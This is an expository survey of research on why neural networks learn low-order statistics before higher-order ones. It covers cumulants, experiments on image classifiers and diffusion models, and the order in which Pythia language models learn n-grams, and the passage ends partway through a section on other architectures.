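# Why neural networks learn low-order statistics before higher-order ones

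## What it means to learn low-order statistics first

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters from examples, and networks learn some regularities in the examples before others. Image classifiers respond first to the average appearance of each class and to the way pairs of pixels vary together, and only later to patterns that involve many pixels. Language models match the frequencies of single words before those of longer sequences. Networks that fit a curve get its broad shape right before its fine wiggles. Researchers call such tendencies simplicity biases. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) introduced the name "distributional simplicity bias" for the one that concerns the statistics of the data, in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*.

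### Loss, SGD and checkpoints

A network's loss measures how serious its mistakes are on a set of examples. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, give the mean squared error as a simple choice, which is the squared difference between the network's output and the correct answer, averaged over the examples. A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) and normally trains on a different loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

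Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the algorithm takes a random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change), and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) denotes the parameters at step t, L the loss on the batch, and η the learning rate, which scales the step. Theorists often study online training, where every step uses a new example. Training longer then always means seeing more data, so a result about how many examples a network needs to learn something is also a result about when it learns it.

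A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved partway through training. A claim about the order of learning is a claim about a series of checkpoints, so we cannot settle it by examining only the finished network. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most AI research for treating a model as a fixed object rather than as one snapshot of a process.

### Moments, covariance and cumulants

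Suppose each input has d coordinates, x₁ to x_d, such as the pixel values of a photograph. A moment of order k is the average, over the data, of a product of k coordinates, with repeats allowed. If E[·] denotes this average, the first-order moments E[xᵢ] make up the mean, and the second-order moments are E[xᵢxⱼ].

The covariance of two coordinates is their second-order moment taken about the mean, E[xᵢxⱼ] − E[xᵢ]E[xⱼ]. Two pixels near the top of outdoor photographs tend to be bright because the sky is bright, so their product has a large average even if they vary independently. In that case, subtracting the product of their means gives a covariance of zero.

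Cumulants carry the same idea to higher orders. A cumulant is the part of a moment that the lower-order moments do not already determine. The mean is the first cumulant and the covariance is the second. At third order the formula is

κ(i,j,k) = E[xᵢxⱼxₖ] − E[xᵢ]E[xⱼxₖ] − E[xⱼ]E[xᵢxₖ] − E[xₖ]E[xᵢxⱼ] + 2E[xᵢ]E[xⱼ]E[xₖ]

and the general rule is to expand log E[exp(ξ·x)] in powers of the auxiliary vector ξ and read off the coefficients, up to factorials. For a Gaussian distribution every cumulant above order two is zero, so its mean and covariance fix it completely.

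Refinetti and colleagues point to a classical theorem that a distribution's nonzero cumulants either end at order one, end at order two (the Gaussian), or continue through infinitely many orders. An experimenter can therefore build data with the right mean and covariance and no higher cumulants, but cannot build data with the right first three cumulants and zeros from there on. This makes the split between order two and the higher orders the easiest to test.

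There are also far more moments at higher orders. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so a distribution over such images has 3,072 first-order moments, about 4.7 million distinct second-order moments and about 4.8 billion distinct third-order moments.

Batterman and Woodward report a small exercise that illustrates what higher-order statistics add. They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, turned every pixel black or white, and computed for each digit the probability that two pixels a fixed shift apart are both white. Then they added a third pixel at a second fixed shift. Digits such as sevens and fours were distinctly easier to tell apart in the three-pixel plots than in the two-pixel plots. These probabilities are moments, not cumulants, so some of the separation may come from lower-order information that the three-pixel moment also contains.

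### Plus-or-minus-one against Gaussian

Take two random variables. One is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The other is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Order | Moment, ±1 | Moment, Gaussian | Cumulant, ±1 | Cumulant, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The ±1 variable has a fourth moment of 1, because its fourth power is always 1. The Gaussian's fourth moment follows from its variance. Four copies of x can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each way contributes the variance squared, which is 1, so the total is 3. For any variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the fourth cumulant is the fourth moment minus 3. It is therefore 1 − 3 = −2 for the ±1 variable and 3 − 3 = 0 for the Gaussian.

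The two variables have identical statistics up to order three. A learner whose output depends only on these statistics will treat the variables alike, however many examples it sees. It has to use statistics of order four or higher to tell them apart.

Telling the two sets of values apart is easy in one dimension, because one set contains only 1 and −1. It becomes hard when the non-Gaussian variable lies along one unknown direction in a high-dimensional space. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) built a classification task of this kind in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*. Inputs in one class are Gaussian noise in d dimensions. Inputs in the other class are Gaussian noise plus a non-Gaussian variable, such as the ±1 variable, along a fixed direction, rescaled along that direction to have variance 1. Both classes then have mean zero and the same covariance. If the ±1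 variable and the noise contribute equally to the variance along that direction, the fourth cumulant there is −2 × (½)² = −0.5. In every perpendicular direction, the inputs are exactly Gaussian.

Principal component analysis, which looks for directions of unusually high variance, finds no difference between these classes, and neither does a linear network. Székely and colleagues showed that with unlimited computing power, the number of examples needed to detect the difference grows in proportion to d. For a wide class of algorithms that run in a reasonable time, it grows as d², though this result depends on a conjecture that has not been proved in general. With d = 1,000, this is roughly the difference between thousands of examples and millions. In their simulations, neural networks succeeded at the task with on the order of d² examples, while random-feature models, whose hidden layer stays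 fixed during training, did no better than guessing with that many.

### The conjecture

Refinetti and colleagues state the distributional simplicity bias as the conjecture that any parametric model (one with adjustable parameters) trained on a classification task with SGD "discriminates its inputs using increasingly higher-order input statistics as training progresses".

The statistics are mainly those of each class, such as the mean and covariance of the cat pictures and those of the dog pictures. A network counts as using only means and covariances for as long as its accuracy on real images would be the same had it trained on Gaussian data with the same class means and covariances. The conjecture does not specify when a network learns each order, and it does not require the network to finish one order before starting the next. As worded, it covers only classification. Later work extends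 the idea to next-token prediction, and *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) extends it to networks that generate images by removing noise.

Earlier simplicity biases concerned the function that a network computes, for example that it learns linear functions before non-linear ones. The new conjecture concerned which features of the data influence the network. Refinetti and colleagues show that these features can change without the function becoming more complex. They train a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped curve, to separate points from two rectangles in a plane, with further coordinates of pure noise. Early in training, the direction of its weights follows the difference between the two class means. Later it moves towards Fisher's linear discriminant, which corrects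 that difference for the covariance within each class. Finally, the fourth-order cumulants tilt the boundary further, towards the line that separates the rectangles perfectly. The boundary is a straight line at every checkpoint, but more statistics determine its angle as training proceeds.

In the perceptron, one kind of bias can be derived from the other. A smooth model is approximately linear in its parameters near their initial values, then approximately quadratic, and so on, and this rising degree makes the perceptron learn from the means first, then the covariances, then the higher cumulants. Refinetti and colleagues doubt that this explanation covers deep networks. The approximation fails early in training for networks that learn their own features, but networks trained on real images keep matching networks trained on close synthetic copies for far longer.

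One could still object that the distinction is verbal, because any statement about which data features matter can be recast as a restriction on the functions a network can learn. Batterman and Woodward, answering a similar objection, grant that this translation sometimes works. But the same network, with the same built-in preferences, can memorise randomly labelled images and fail on new ones, or learn real labels and succeed on new ones. The available functions are the same in both cases, so the structure of the data must explain part of the difference. This argument seems right, but it shows only that data structure matters, not that networks learn low-order statistics first.

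### Three orderings

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the literature uses "several inequivalent notions of simplicity". Three of them include a claim about what is learned first, and these are easy to confuse. The conjecture describes the ordering by moments.

The claim about n-grams is that language models in training match the unigram statistics of text first, then the bigram statistics, then the trigram statistics. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and these statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples. In the text "the cat saw the dog", with each word as one token, a model that has only the unigram statistics gives "the" a probability of 2/5 at every position. With bigram statistics, it can predict that "cat" or "dog" follows "the", each with probability 1/2. With trigram statistics, it can predict that "dog" follows "saw the". This claim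 is closely related to the one about moments, because a suitable coding of tokens as vectors turns n-gram frequencies into moments.

The third ordering is also by frequency, but here frequency means how quickly a function's output changes as its input changes. The function sin(2πx) + sin(20πx) is the sum of a slow wave, which completes one cycle between x = 0 and x = 1, and a fast wave, which completes ten. A network trained to fit this function tends to get the slow wave right first, which is called spectral bias.

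Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for another. Biderman and colleagues note that spectral bias concerns the learned function and the distributional bias concerns the data, and that the two are "not straightforward generalizations of each other". Fourier methods can even be used to study the ordering by moments without separating fast variation from slow. For example, *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) compares the amplitudes of the waves that make up an image, which carry its pairwise statistics, with their phases, which carry the higher-order ones.

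### Two explanations

The gradient account is one of two main explanations for why networks learn low orders first. It holds that, near a random starting point, the lowest order of statistics that helps with the task produces the largest gradient, and SGD follows the gradient. Bardone and colleagues derive this for a very simple denoising network trained on synthetic data. Higher orders take effect later, once the weights have turned far enough towards the relevant directions for the weaker signal to grow.

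The loss–complexity account holds that training first favours simple solutions with higher loss, then complex ones with lower loss. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings can give the same function, describes the same shift in Bayesian inference as the amount of data grows. On this view, networks learn higher-order statistics late because solutions that use them are more complex, and training favours those solutions only when their lower loss outweighs the added complexity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) formulates this trade-off in terms of data compression.

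## Image models: means and covariances before higher moments

Experimenters can test whether an image classifier relies on means and covariances early in training by altering either its training images or its test images. Refinetti and colleagues trained networks on synthetic images with the same means and covariances as photographs, and measured how far into training these networks performed as well as one trained on the photographs themselves. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks on photographs and tested each checkpoint on altered images.

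### Training on copies of CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Refinetti and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, separately on these photographs and on each of three synthetic versions, which they call clones. They started every network from the same initial parameters and tested it only on real CIFAR-10 photographs.

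The crudest clone is a mixture of ten Gaussians, each with the mean and covariance of one class's photographs. For the next clone, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on each class. A GAN is an image generator trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Ordinary GANs produced attractive pictures with the wrong covariance and sometimes the wrong mean, so they used a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), whose samples approached the right values of both. The most faithful clone, cifar5m, is an existing set of images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, with labels from a separate classifier.

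| Training images | What they share with the photographs | Steps for which accuracy on real photographs matches the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Mean and covariance of each class | about 50 |
| WGAN | Mean, covariance and some higher-order structure | about 1,000 |
| cifar5m | Mean, covariance and more higher-order structure | about 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, therefore, training on real photographs helped a network no more than training on Gaussian images with the same class means and covariances. After that, the network trained on photographs outperformed the one trained on Gaussian images, so it must have been using something that the Gaussian images lack. It began to outperform the WGAN network later, and the cifar5m network later still.

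All this happens early in training. With batches of 128 images, 50 steps cover about an eighth of one pass through the 50,000 training photographs, and 2,000 steps cover about five of the full run's 200 passes.

The same stages appeared in a fully connected two-layer network, in LeNet (a small convolutional network from 1998), in DenseNet121 (a much deeper one) and in a vision transformer, which has no convolutions and treats an image as a sequence of patches. In the long run, the two-layer network classified photographs better after training on the Gaussian clone than after training on the WGAN clone, although the WGAN images look far more realistic. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that exact means and covariances matter more to such a simple network than the approximate higher cumulants of the WGAN images. LeNet, by contrast, did better after training on the WGAN clone.

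### Objections to the clone experiment

To test whether random starting weights cause the ordering, Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 that had already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Random weights might matter because each first-layer neuron in a fully connected network adds up many pixels with independent random weights. By the central limit theorem, such sums are close to Gaussian for most kinds of image, which would hide higher cumulants from the rest of the network. The pretrained ResNet18 had large, strongly correlated weights when the CIFAR-10 training began. It learned faster than the network with random weights, but it also learned distributions of increasing complexity, so random weights cannot be the whole explanation.

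A network trained on photographs may also outperform one trained on the Gaussian clone because it learns that a class has subgroups, rather than because it uses higher cumulants within the class. To test this, the same team merged the ten classes into two: cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses against planes, cars, birds, ships and trucks. (Birds went with the vehicles because their pictures, like those of ships, tend to have blue backgrounds.) They then trained LeNet on two clones, one with a Gaussian for each merged class and the other with a Gaussian for each original class. If LeNet learned the subgroups first, training on the ten-Gaussian clone should have matched training on the photographs for longer. Both clones matched the photographs for the same number of steps, though the ten-Gaussian clone gave better accuracy in the end. The ten-Gaussian clone did contain some higher cumulants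 of each merged class, because a mixture of five Gaussians is not itself Gaussian, but these were apparently not the ones that LeNet used first.

The results are less clear for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of the same kind of image. The team had only enough computing power for a Gaussian clone. For the two-layer network and LeNet, the clone matched the photographs at the start of training, but for the deeper networks the two diverged very early. One possible reason is that the clone was poor. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. That is too few to determine the covariance of the 1,024 pixels in even one colour channel, and the estimate has no variance in more than half of the possible directions. Another possible reason is that deep networks use higher-order statistics almost from the beginning when they have many classes to separate. The experiment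 does not show which explanation is right.

Even for CIFAR-10, the Gaussian clone only approximates the second-order statistics. Refinetti and colleagues sampled each colour channel from its own mixture, which captures covariances within a channel but apparently not between channels. They also clipped pixel values to the range 0 to 255, which slightly shifts the means and covariances and makes the samples slightly non-Gaussian. These errors would tend to make the clone fall behind too soon, so they do not undermine the finding that it keeps pace at first. However, they make the figure of 50 steps less informative about when higher cumulants begin to matter.

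A more basic limitation is that matching accuracy does not show which statistics a network computes. The experiment shows that class means and covariances are enough to reach the accuracy the baseline network has after 50 steps. The baseline network could in principle reach that accuracy another way, since two classifiers can each label about 30% of images correctly without getting the same images right. Refinetti and colleagues call for more fine-grained comparisons than test accuracy. Altering the test images is a more direct test, because it shows what a given network responds to.

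### Grafting one class's statistics onto another

Belrose and colleagues propose two tests of whether a network uses statistics only up to order k. If we give pictures of airplanes the low-order statistics of trucks, the network should classify them as trucks. If we remove all information above order k, the network should perform as well as before. They motivate the expected order of learning with a Taylor expansion of the loss, which belongs with the gradient account.

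To change airplanes into statistical trucks, they use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving the samples as little as possible. Let μ_P and Σ_P be the mean and covariance of the source class, and μ_Q and Σ_Q those of the target class. The map that takes the source statistics to the target statistics, with the smallest average squared change to the images, is

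T(x) = A(x − μ_P) + μ_Q

A = Σ_P^(−1/2) (Σ_P^(1/2) Σ_Q Σ_P^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_P^(−1/2)

For a single pixel, A is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Suppose a pixel has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2 in pictures of airplanes, and mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1 in pictures of trucks. If the pixel is 0.8 in an airplane picture, one standard deviation above the airplane mean, the map changes it to 0.5, one standard deviation above the truck mean. The matrix version does this for all 3,072 coordinates together and also matches their covariances to those of the target class, since A Σ_P A = Σ_Q. This works even if the source images are not Gaussian. With ten classes there are 90 such maps, one for each ordered pair.

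The map transforms the higher cumulants of the airplanes with the same matrix A, but it does not depend on the higher cumulants of the trucks. If a network classifies the edited airplanes as trucks, the obvious reason is the means and covariances taken from the trucks.

For first-order edits, Belrose and colleagues mainly use quantile normalisation, one coordinate at a time. A value at the 90th percentile of that pixel's values in airplane pictures becomes the 90th percentile of its values in truck pictures. This leaves the correlations between pixels largely intact. When they edited a photograph of a Pekinese dog towards the goldfish class, the result was still plainly a dog, with somewhat darker grass and reddish fur. The label "first-order" is slightly loose, because the edit matches the whole distribution of each pixel, including its variance and skewness. But nearly all the moments above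 order one in an image involve several different pixels, and the edit is not designed to match those. The team also derived a stricter edit that shifts a mean to a chosen value while keeping every pixel in its valid range.

They trained two modern kinds of classifier on the original photographs, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2. They trained each in five sizes for 65,536 steps with the AdamW optimiser. As a check, they also trained a third kind, RegNet-Y, using SGD with momentum. They counted a network's answer on an edited image as correct if it matched the target class. Random guessing would score 10%, and a network unaffected by the edit would score well below that, because it would still classify the image as the source class.

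Between roughly step 16 and step 4,096, all the models tended to assign the quantile-normalised images to the target class, with a peak at step 512 (2⁹). On images with edited means and covariances, ConvNeXt peaked after 1,024 steps (2¹⁰), when it assigned just over 40% to the target class. At this stage, changing an image's low-order statistics often changes the network's prediction to the class those statistics came from, even though the edit took nothing else from that class. Matching accuracy alone could not have shown this. Some of the edited images that ConvNeXt did not assign to the target class may be ordinary mistakes of a half-trained classifier, and others may reflect higher-order features that the network had already begun to use.

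These peaks come later than step 50 of the clone experiment, but they mark a different event. Real photographs first gave ResNet18 an advantage over Gaussian ones at about step 50, whereas the means and covariances had their greatest influence on ConvNeXt at step 1,024. A network can start to use higher orders long before the influence of lower ones peaks. Steps in the two studies are also not equivalent, because ConvNeXt spent its first 2,000 steps on a warm-up, during which the learning rate gradually rises to its full value.

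### Deleting higher-order information

For the other test, Belrose and colleagues needed images that contain the low-order statistics of a class and as little else as possible. The maximum-entropy distribution fits this requirement because it is the most random distribution with the required statistics. If those statistics are a mean and a covariance, and the values can be any real numbers, it is the Gaussian. For a first-order version, they sampled each pixel independently from the values it takes in the class, which preserves each pixel's distribution but removes any dependence between pixels.

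Accuracy on the independent-pixel samples peaked earlier in training than accuracy on the Gaussian samples, and at a lower value. The distributional simplicity bias predicts this order. On some data sets, some models were temporarily more accurate on the independent-pixel samples than on real validation photographs. A plausible reason is that, for a network that can use only pixel averages, the way light and shape vary together in real photographs is noise, which the independent-pixel samples remove.

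Gaussian samples, however, are unbounded, so with 3,072 coordinates a typical sample has some pixels darker than black or brighter than white. A classifier might quickly learn the valid range of pixel values, and then fail on Gaussian images because of their impossible pixels and not because they lack higher-order structure. Belrose and colleagues therefore made another set of images with the right means and covariances and every pixel in the valid range. There is no general formula for the maximum-entropy distribution under these constraints, so they took a finite set of images and adjusted them by gradient steps until their statistics matched those of the class, while maximising an estimate of the entropy. Accuracy on these images also peaked, later than on ordinary Gaussian samples, so the staging does not depend on the impossible pixels.

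### Why the sensitivity fades

Later in training, the networks stop responding in this way, and by the end their accuracy on the altered images has often fallen below 10%. Accuracy falls on grafted images because an edited airplane keeps much of the shape of an airplane. A trained network recognises the shape and answers "airplane", which the experimenters count as wrong. Maximum-entropy samples lack the edges and shapes that the trained network has come to depend on, so its guesses become unreliable.

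The fall shows only that the low-order statistics no longer determine the answer by themselves. The finished network may still use means and covariances, because the grafting test sets low-order evidence against higher-order evidence, and a network that uses both can classify the image by its shape.

How far accuracy falls depends on the dataset, and it falls very little for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Belrose and colleagues think this is because these datasets' means and covariances are almost enough to produce realistic pictures. The synthetic digits they made from these statistics are clearly recognisable, while the corresponding CIFAR-10 pictures look nothing like airplanes or frogs. If the synthetic images already look real, a network can learn higher-order features without getting worse at classifying those images.

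SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs, is an exception in the other direction. None of the models beat random guessing on its first-order synthetic images. The researchers suspect that the fonts, colours and backgrounds vary too much for a pixel's average value to be of much use in identifying the digit. For example, a dark 3 on a light wall and a light 3 on a dark wall cancel out in the average. In CIFARNet, a new set of 200,000 larger photographs that the team compiled from ImageNet, the pattern was the same as in CIFAR-10, but accuracy on second-order samples peaked lower. The researchers suggest that networks may move on to higher-order statistics faster when images have more pixels. The size of the model made very little difference to any of the curves.

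These experiments have another possible explanation. Biderman and colleagues point out that networks might favour whatever patterns occur most often in training, and that low-order patterns might happen to be the most common because of nature or the way people collect data. The SVHN result partly fits this explanation, because networks do not pass through a first-order stage when first-order statistics carry no useful signal. But it fits the distributional simplicity bias equally well, since no learning method can classify digits using statistics that do not distinguish them. Separating the two explanations would require data in which higher-order patterns are both useful and more frequent than low-order ones.

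### Networks that remove noise

All these experiments concern classifiers. Bardone and colleagues extended the test to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and then generate new images by starting from pure noise. Training such a model means taking a clean image x₀, mixing it with Gaussian noise z,

x_t = e^(−t) x₀ + √(1 − e^(−2t)) z,

and adjusting the network to predict the noise. When t is small the picture is almost clean, and when t is large it is almost pure noise. No class labels are involved.

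The team trained a U-net, a convolutional network common in image generation, on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 levels of noise. During training, they measured how well it removed noise from unseen real images and from two kinds of Gaussian surrogate. One kind matched only the mean of the real images, and the other matched their mean and covariance. At first the loss was the same on all three. Then it levelled off on the mean-only surrogate but kept falling on the other two. The loss on real images matched the loss on the surrogate with both mean and covariance until about 1,000 steps, after which it was lower on real images. The team found the same sequence with 100,000 photographs of faces from CelebA, though the curves were noisier.

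Up to step 1,000, the U-net performs as a linear denoiser would, with equal loss on real images and on the Gaussian surrogate. A linear denoiser's output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so its squared error is a polynomial of degree two in the pixels. The average of such a polynomial depends only on the mean and covariance of the data, so a linear denoiser has exactly the same loss on real images as on the Gaussian surrogate, whatever its weights. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) gives the corresponding result for generation, that a trained linear denoiser generates Gaussian images with the mean and covariance of its training data. Two data sets that share these therefore produce identical output. The widening gap between the two surrogates over the same steps is separate evidence that the U-net is learning the covariance.

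The comparison depends on the noise level. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that even fully trained diffusion models stay close to the Gaussian solution when the noise is strong. Equal losses at such noise levels are weak evidence of how far training has progressed, and averaging the loss over all levels could hide early use of higher-order statistics at low noise. Bardone and colleagues therefore also measured the loss at a single fixed level and found the same sequence.

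### A simplified model of the denoiser

To explain the delay, the same team studied synthetic inputs with two special directions, u and v, in d dimensions:

x = √β_u λ u + √β_v ν v + z

Here λ is a standard Gaussian variable, ν is +1 or −1 with equal chance, z is Gaussian noise, and the β's set the strength of the two signals. Along u, the inputs are Gaussian with extra variance, so the covariance reveals this direction. The direction v is hidden as in the classification task of Székely and colleagues, so when λ and ν are independent, only cumulants of order four and above reveal it.

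The denoiser in this model has one neuron, whose weight vector w is trained by online SGD and rescaled to length 1 after every step. Bardone and colleagues prove that w aligns with u after on the order of d log² d samples. If λ and ν are independent, aligning with v takes at least on the order of d³ samples. But if λ and ν are positively correlated, and the initial w has components of the same sign along u and v, then w aligns with v about as quickly as with u. Real images may well be closer to the correlated case, since a photograph's coarse light-and-dark pattern is rarely independent of where its edges are.

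The version with independent signals predicts a much longer delay than the U-net showed. A greyscale CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so d² is about a million and d³ about a billion. With 100 images per step, the U-net had processed only about 100,000 images, including repeats, when its loss on real images dropped below its loss on the surrogate. Bardone and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain such a quick separation, even if a better algorithm needed only d² samples. They suspect the mismatch arises because the higher-order signal is completely isolated in this version. Their proofs are also for a single neuron trained with SGD, while the U-net was trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

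If w is not required to keep length 1, many choices of the neuron's response function cause the weights to shrink towards zero, and the neuron learns nothing about v. In simulations with 100 dimensions, this happened to a network with one hidden neuron but not to one with 100 hidden neurons.

*Denoising Is Stein* (Wang, 2026) offers a reason for the two stages. Once a denoiser contains the best Gaussian fit to the data, its remaining error carries information only about moments that the fit gets wrong. For data made of two identical Gaussian clusters placed symmetrically around zero, the lowest such moment is the fourth, so after the denoiser learns the covariance, the next useful signal is of order four. Wang also shows that the number of clean examples need not grow as d³. A specially designed learner that reuses each clean example with many different samples of noise can find a direction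 like v from about d² log d of them. In experiments with d between 64 and 192, the training set needed by a small network that reused its examples grew roughly as d². Ordinary diffusion training also reuses its images with fresh noise, which may account for part of the gap between the theory of Bardone and colleagues and the results from their U-net.

### Third order against fourth

The conjecture concerns every order, but these experiments mostly separate the first two orders from all higher ones. In the clone experiment, this follows from the theorem that no distribution has exactly three non-zero orders of cumulant. After the Gaussian mixture, Refinetti and colleagues therefore had to use image generators whose higher cumulants nobody had chosen, and the WGAN and cifar5m clones differ from each other and from the photographs at many orders. Refinetti and colleagues reason that the third-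 and fourth-order cumulants of both clones probably differ from those of real photographs, so a network that responded to all of these cumulants should have diverged from both clones soon after it diverged from the Gaussian one. Because it took far longer, they infer that only part of each higher cumulant matters at that stage, perhaps a few dominant directions.

The denoising model also skips the third order because the third cumulant of its ±1 variable is zero. Ricci and colleagues found that networks use the amplitudes of an image's waves before their phases, but this again compares pairwise statistics with all the higher orders together.

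Maximum-entropy samples avoid the theorem's restriction because their cumulants above the chosen order need not be zero. Belrose and colleagues made samples that match the first three orders with every pixel in the valid range, but the sequence of peaks they describe covers only first-order and second-order samples. The computation required is a serious obstacle to matching higher orders. For the 64-by-64 colour images of CIFARNet, matching the first two orders took about 65 seconds on one graphics processor, and matching the first three took 36 hours. The full table of third-order statistics would have filled nearly eight terabytes, so they matched it slice by slice without ever computing the whole table. Even for the smaller CIFAR-10 images, a table of fourth-order moments would have about 9 × 10¹³ entries, 3,072 times as many as the third-order table.

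## Language models: single-token and pair frequencies before longer patterns

In text, some third- and fourth-order statistics are easy to collect because they are counts of short runs of tokens. Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies are moments, so the distributional simplicity bias predicts that language models learn shorter n-grams before longer ones. Researchers have tested this on real text and on artificial languages, where they can calculate the loss achievable with each kind of statistic.

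### N-gram frequencies as moments

To compute moments of text, we first turn its tokens into numbers. One-hot encoding gives each position one coordinate for every token in the vocabulary. The coordinate for the token at that position is 1, and the others are 0. If the vocabulary is "cat" and "dog", the text "cat dog" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1).

Now multiply the coordinate for "token 1 is a" by the coordinate for "token 2 is b". The product is 1 if the text begins with ab and 0 otherwise, so its average over many texts is the frequency of ab at those positions:

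E[1(x₁ = a) · 1(x₂ = b)] = P(x₁ = a and x₂ = b)

The corresponding covariance is P(x₁ = a and x₂ = b) − P(x₁ = a)P(x₂ = b). It is zero if the pair occurs exactly as often as the two single-token frequencies imply.

The first theorem of Belrose and colleagues generalises this to every order by showing that the moments of one-hot text are exactly its n-gram statistics. A moment is the average of a product of coordinates, each of which is 1 if a particular token appears at a particular position and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only when every factor is 1, so its average is the probability that all those tokens appear at those positions. Repeating a coordinate doesn't change the product, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0.

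Language models multiply each one-hot vector by an embedding matrix, which gives the token a shorter vector of learned numbers. By the second theorem, if two distributions over texts have the same n-gram statistics up to order k, their embedded versions have the same moments up to order k for any fixed embedding matrix. Each embedding coordinate is a weighted sum of one-hot coordinates, so a product of k embedding coordinates expands into a weighted sum of products of k one-hot coordinates, whose averages are determined by the n-gram statistics. The converse can fail. If an embedding gives two tokens the same vector, replacing one with the other changes the n-gram frequencies without changing the embedding moments.

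In these theorems, an n-gram statistic is the probability that certain tokens appear at certain positions, which need not be next to each other. Pairs with gaps therefore count, such as "the" followed two places later by "dog", whereas ordinary bigram frequencies cover only adjacent tokens. A text of 2,049 tokens has about 2.1 million pairs of positions, and only 2,048 of them are adjacent. Belrose and colleagues left the gapped pairs out of their experiments because they would have needed far more memory and storage. Synthetic text with the right bigram frequencies therefore matches only part of the second-order statistics of real text, while the Gaussian images in their other experiments matched the whole covariance.

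### Pythia on unigram and bigram text

The same team tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, which has published checkpoints from throughout their training, spaced more closely near the start. The team counted unigrams and bigrams in the Pile, Pythia's training text, and used the counts to generate maximum-entropy text. They drew each token of the unigram text independently according to its frequency, and generated the bigram text with a Markov chain, which draws each token according to how often it follows the previous one. They then measured each checkpoint's loss on 4,096 sequences of each kind.

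Loss is reported in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. The entropy of the unigram source is 2.89 bits per byte, and that of the bigram source is 2.04. These are the lowest average losses any predictor can achieve on text from each source.

On both unigram and bigram text, the loss fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. It reached its low point earlier on unigram text than on bigram text, as the distributional simplicity bias predicts. The minimum loss was also higher on unigram text, but this adds little support for the bias because the unigram source has higher entropy.

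The loss probably rose because the synthetic text lacks the longer patterns that the model has begun to rely on, which is also why the image classifiers' accuracy fell on synthetic images. On 3-gram and 4-gram text, for which the team used counts from only part of the Pile, the loss did not rise again, although the 3-gram loss levelled off at about the same time. The curves are therefore clear evidence that the model learns unigrams before bigrams, but they have no separate turning points for trigrams and 4-grams.

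Repeated runs with different random seeds gave almost the same curves. Retraining the two smallest models with a much longer warm-up of 14,300 steps did not consistently change the curves' shape. So the early timing is not just a side effect of the usual learning-rate schedule.

### The second fall in loss

The image classifiers showed nothing like the second fall. Belrose and colleagues think the fall is caused by in-context learning, in which the model uses the earlier part of a sequence to better predict the rest. Hundreds of tokens in random order provide enough evidence that neighbouring tokens carry no information about each other, and a model that can use this evidence will predict better from token frequencies alone.

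If this is right, the loss should be lower at later positions in a sequence, but only at later checkpoints. The team tested this on six checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model. Early in training, the loss was the same at every position, so the first low point came from frequencies stored in the parameters. By step 1,000, the loss on unigram text declined somewhat along the sequence, and after step 8,000 this decline was larger. On bigram text, the decline appeared only after step 8,000. At these later checkpoints, the loss also rose over the first few tokens before falling. This makes sense because the first token of a unigram sequence, or the first two of a bigram sequence, could equally well have come from real text.

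This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and six checkpoints give only a rough idea of the timing. The timing fits unigram text better than bigram text. On bigram text, the loss starts to fall again at around step 1,000, well before the checkpoints with a clear in-context effect. In the smallest models, the loss rises again late in training. The researchers speculate that all the models learn n-gram statistics early and later overwrite them with more sophisticated features, and that larger models have room to keep both.

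### Other architectures and real text

Pythia models are all transformers, which use attention to combine information from different positions. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, asked whether other designs go through the same phases. They trained 18 models of 130 to 169 million parameters, six each of a transformer, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). They trained all 18 on the same text in the same order for 4,000 steps. Including Pythia and a set of GPT-2 models, they had 1,418 checkpoints.

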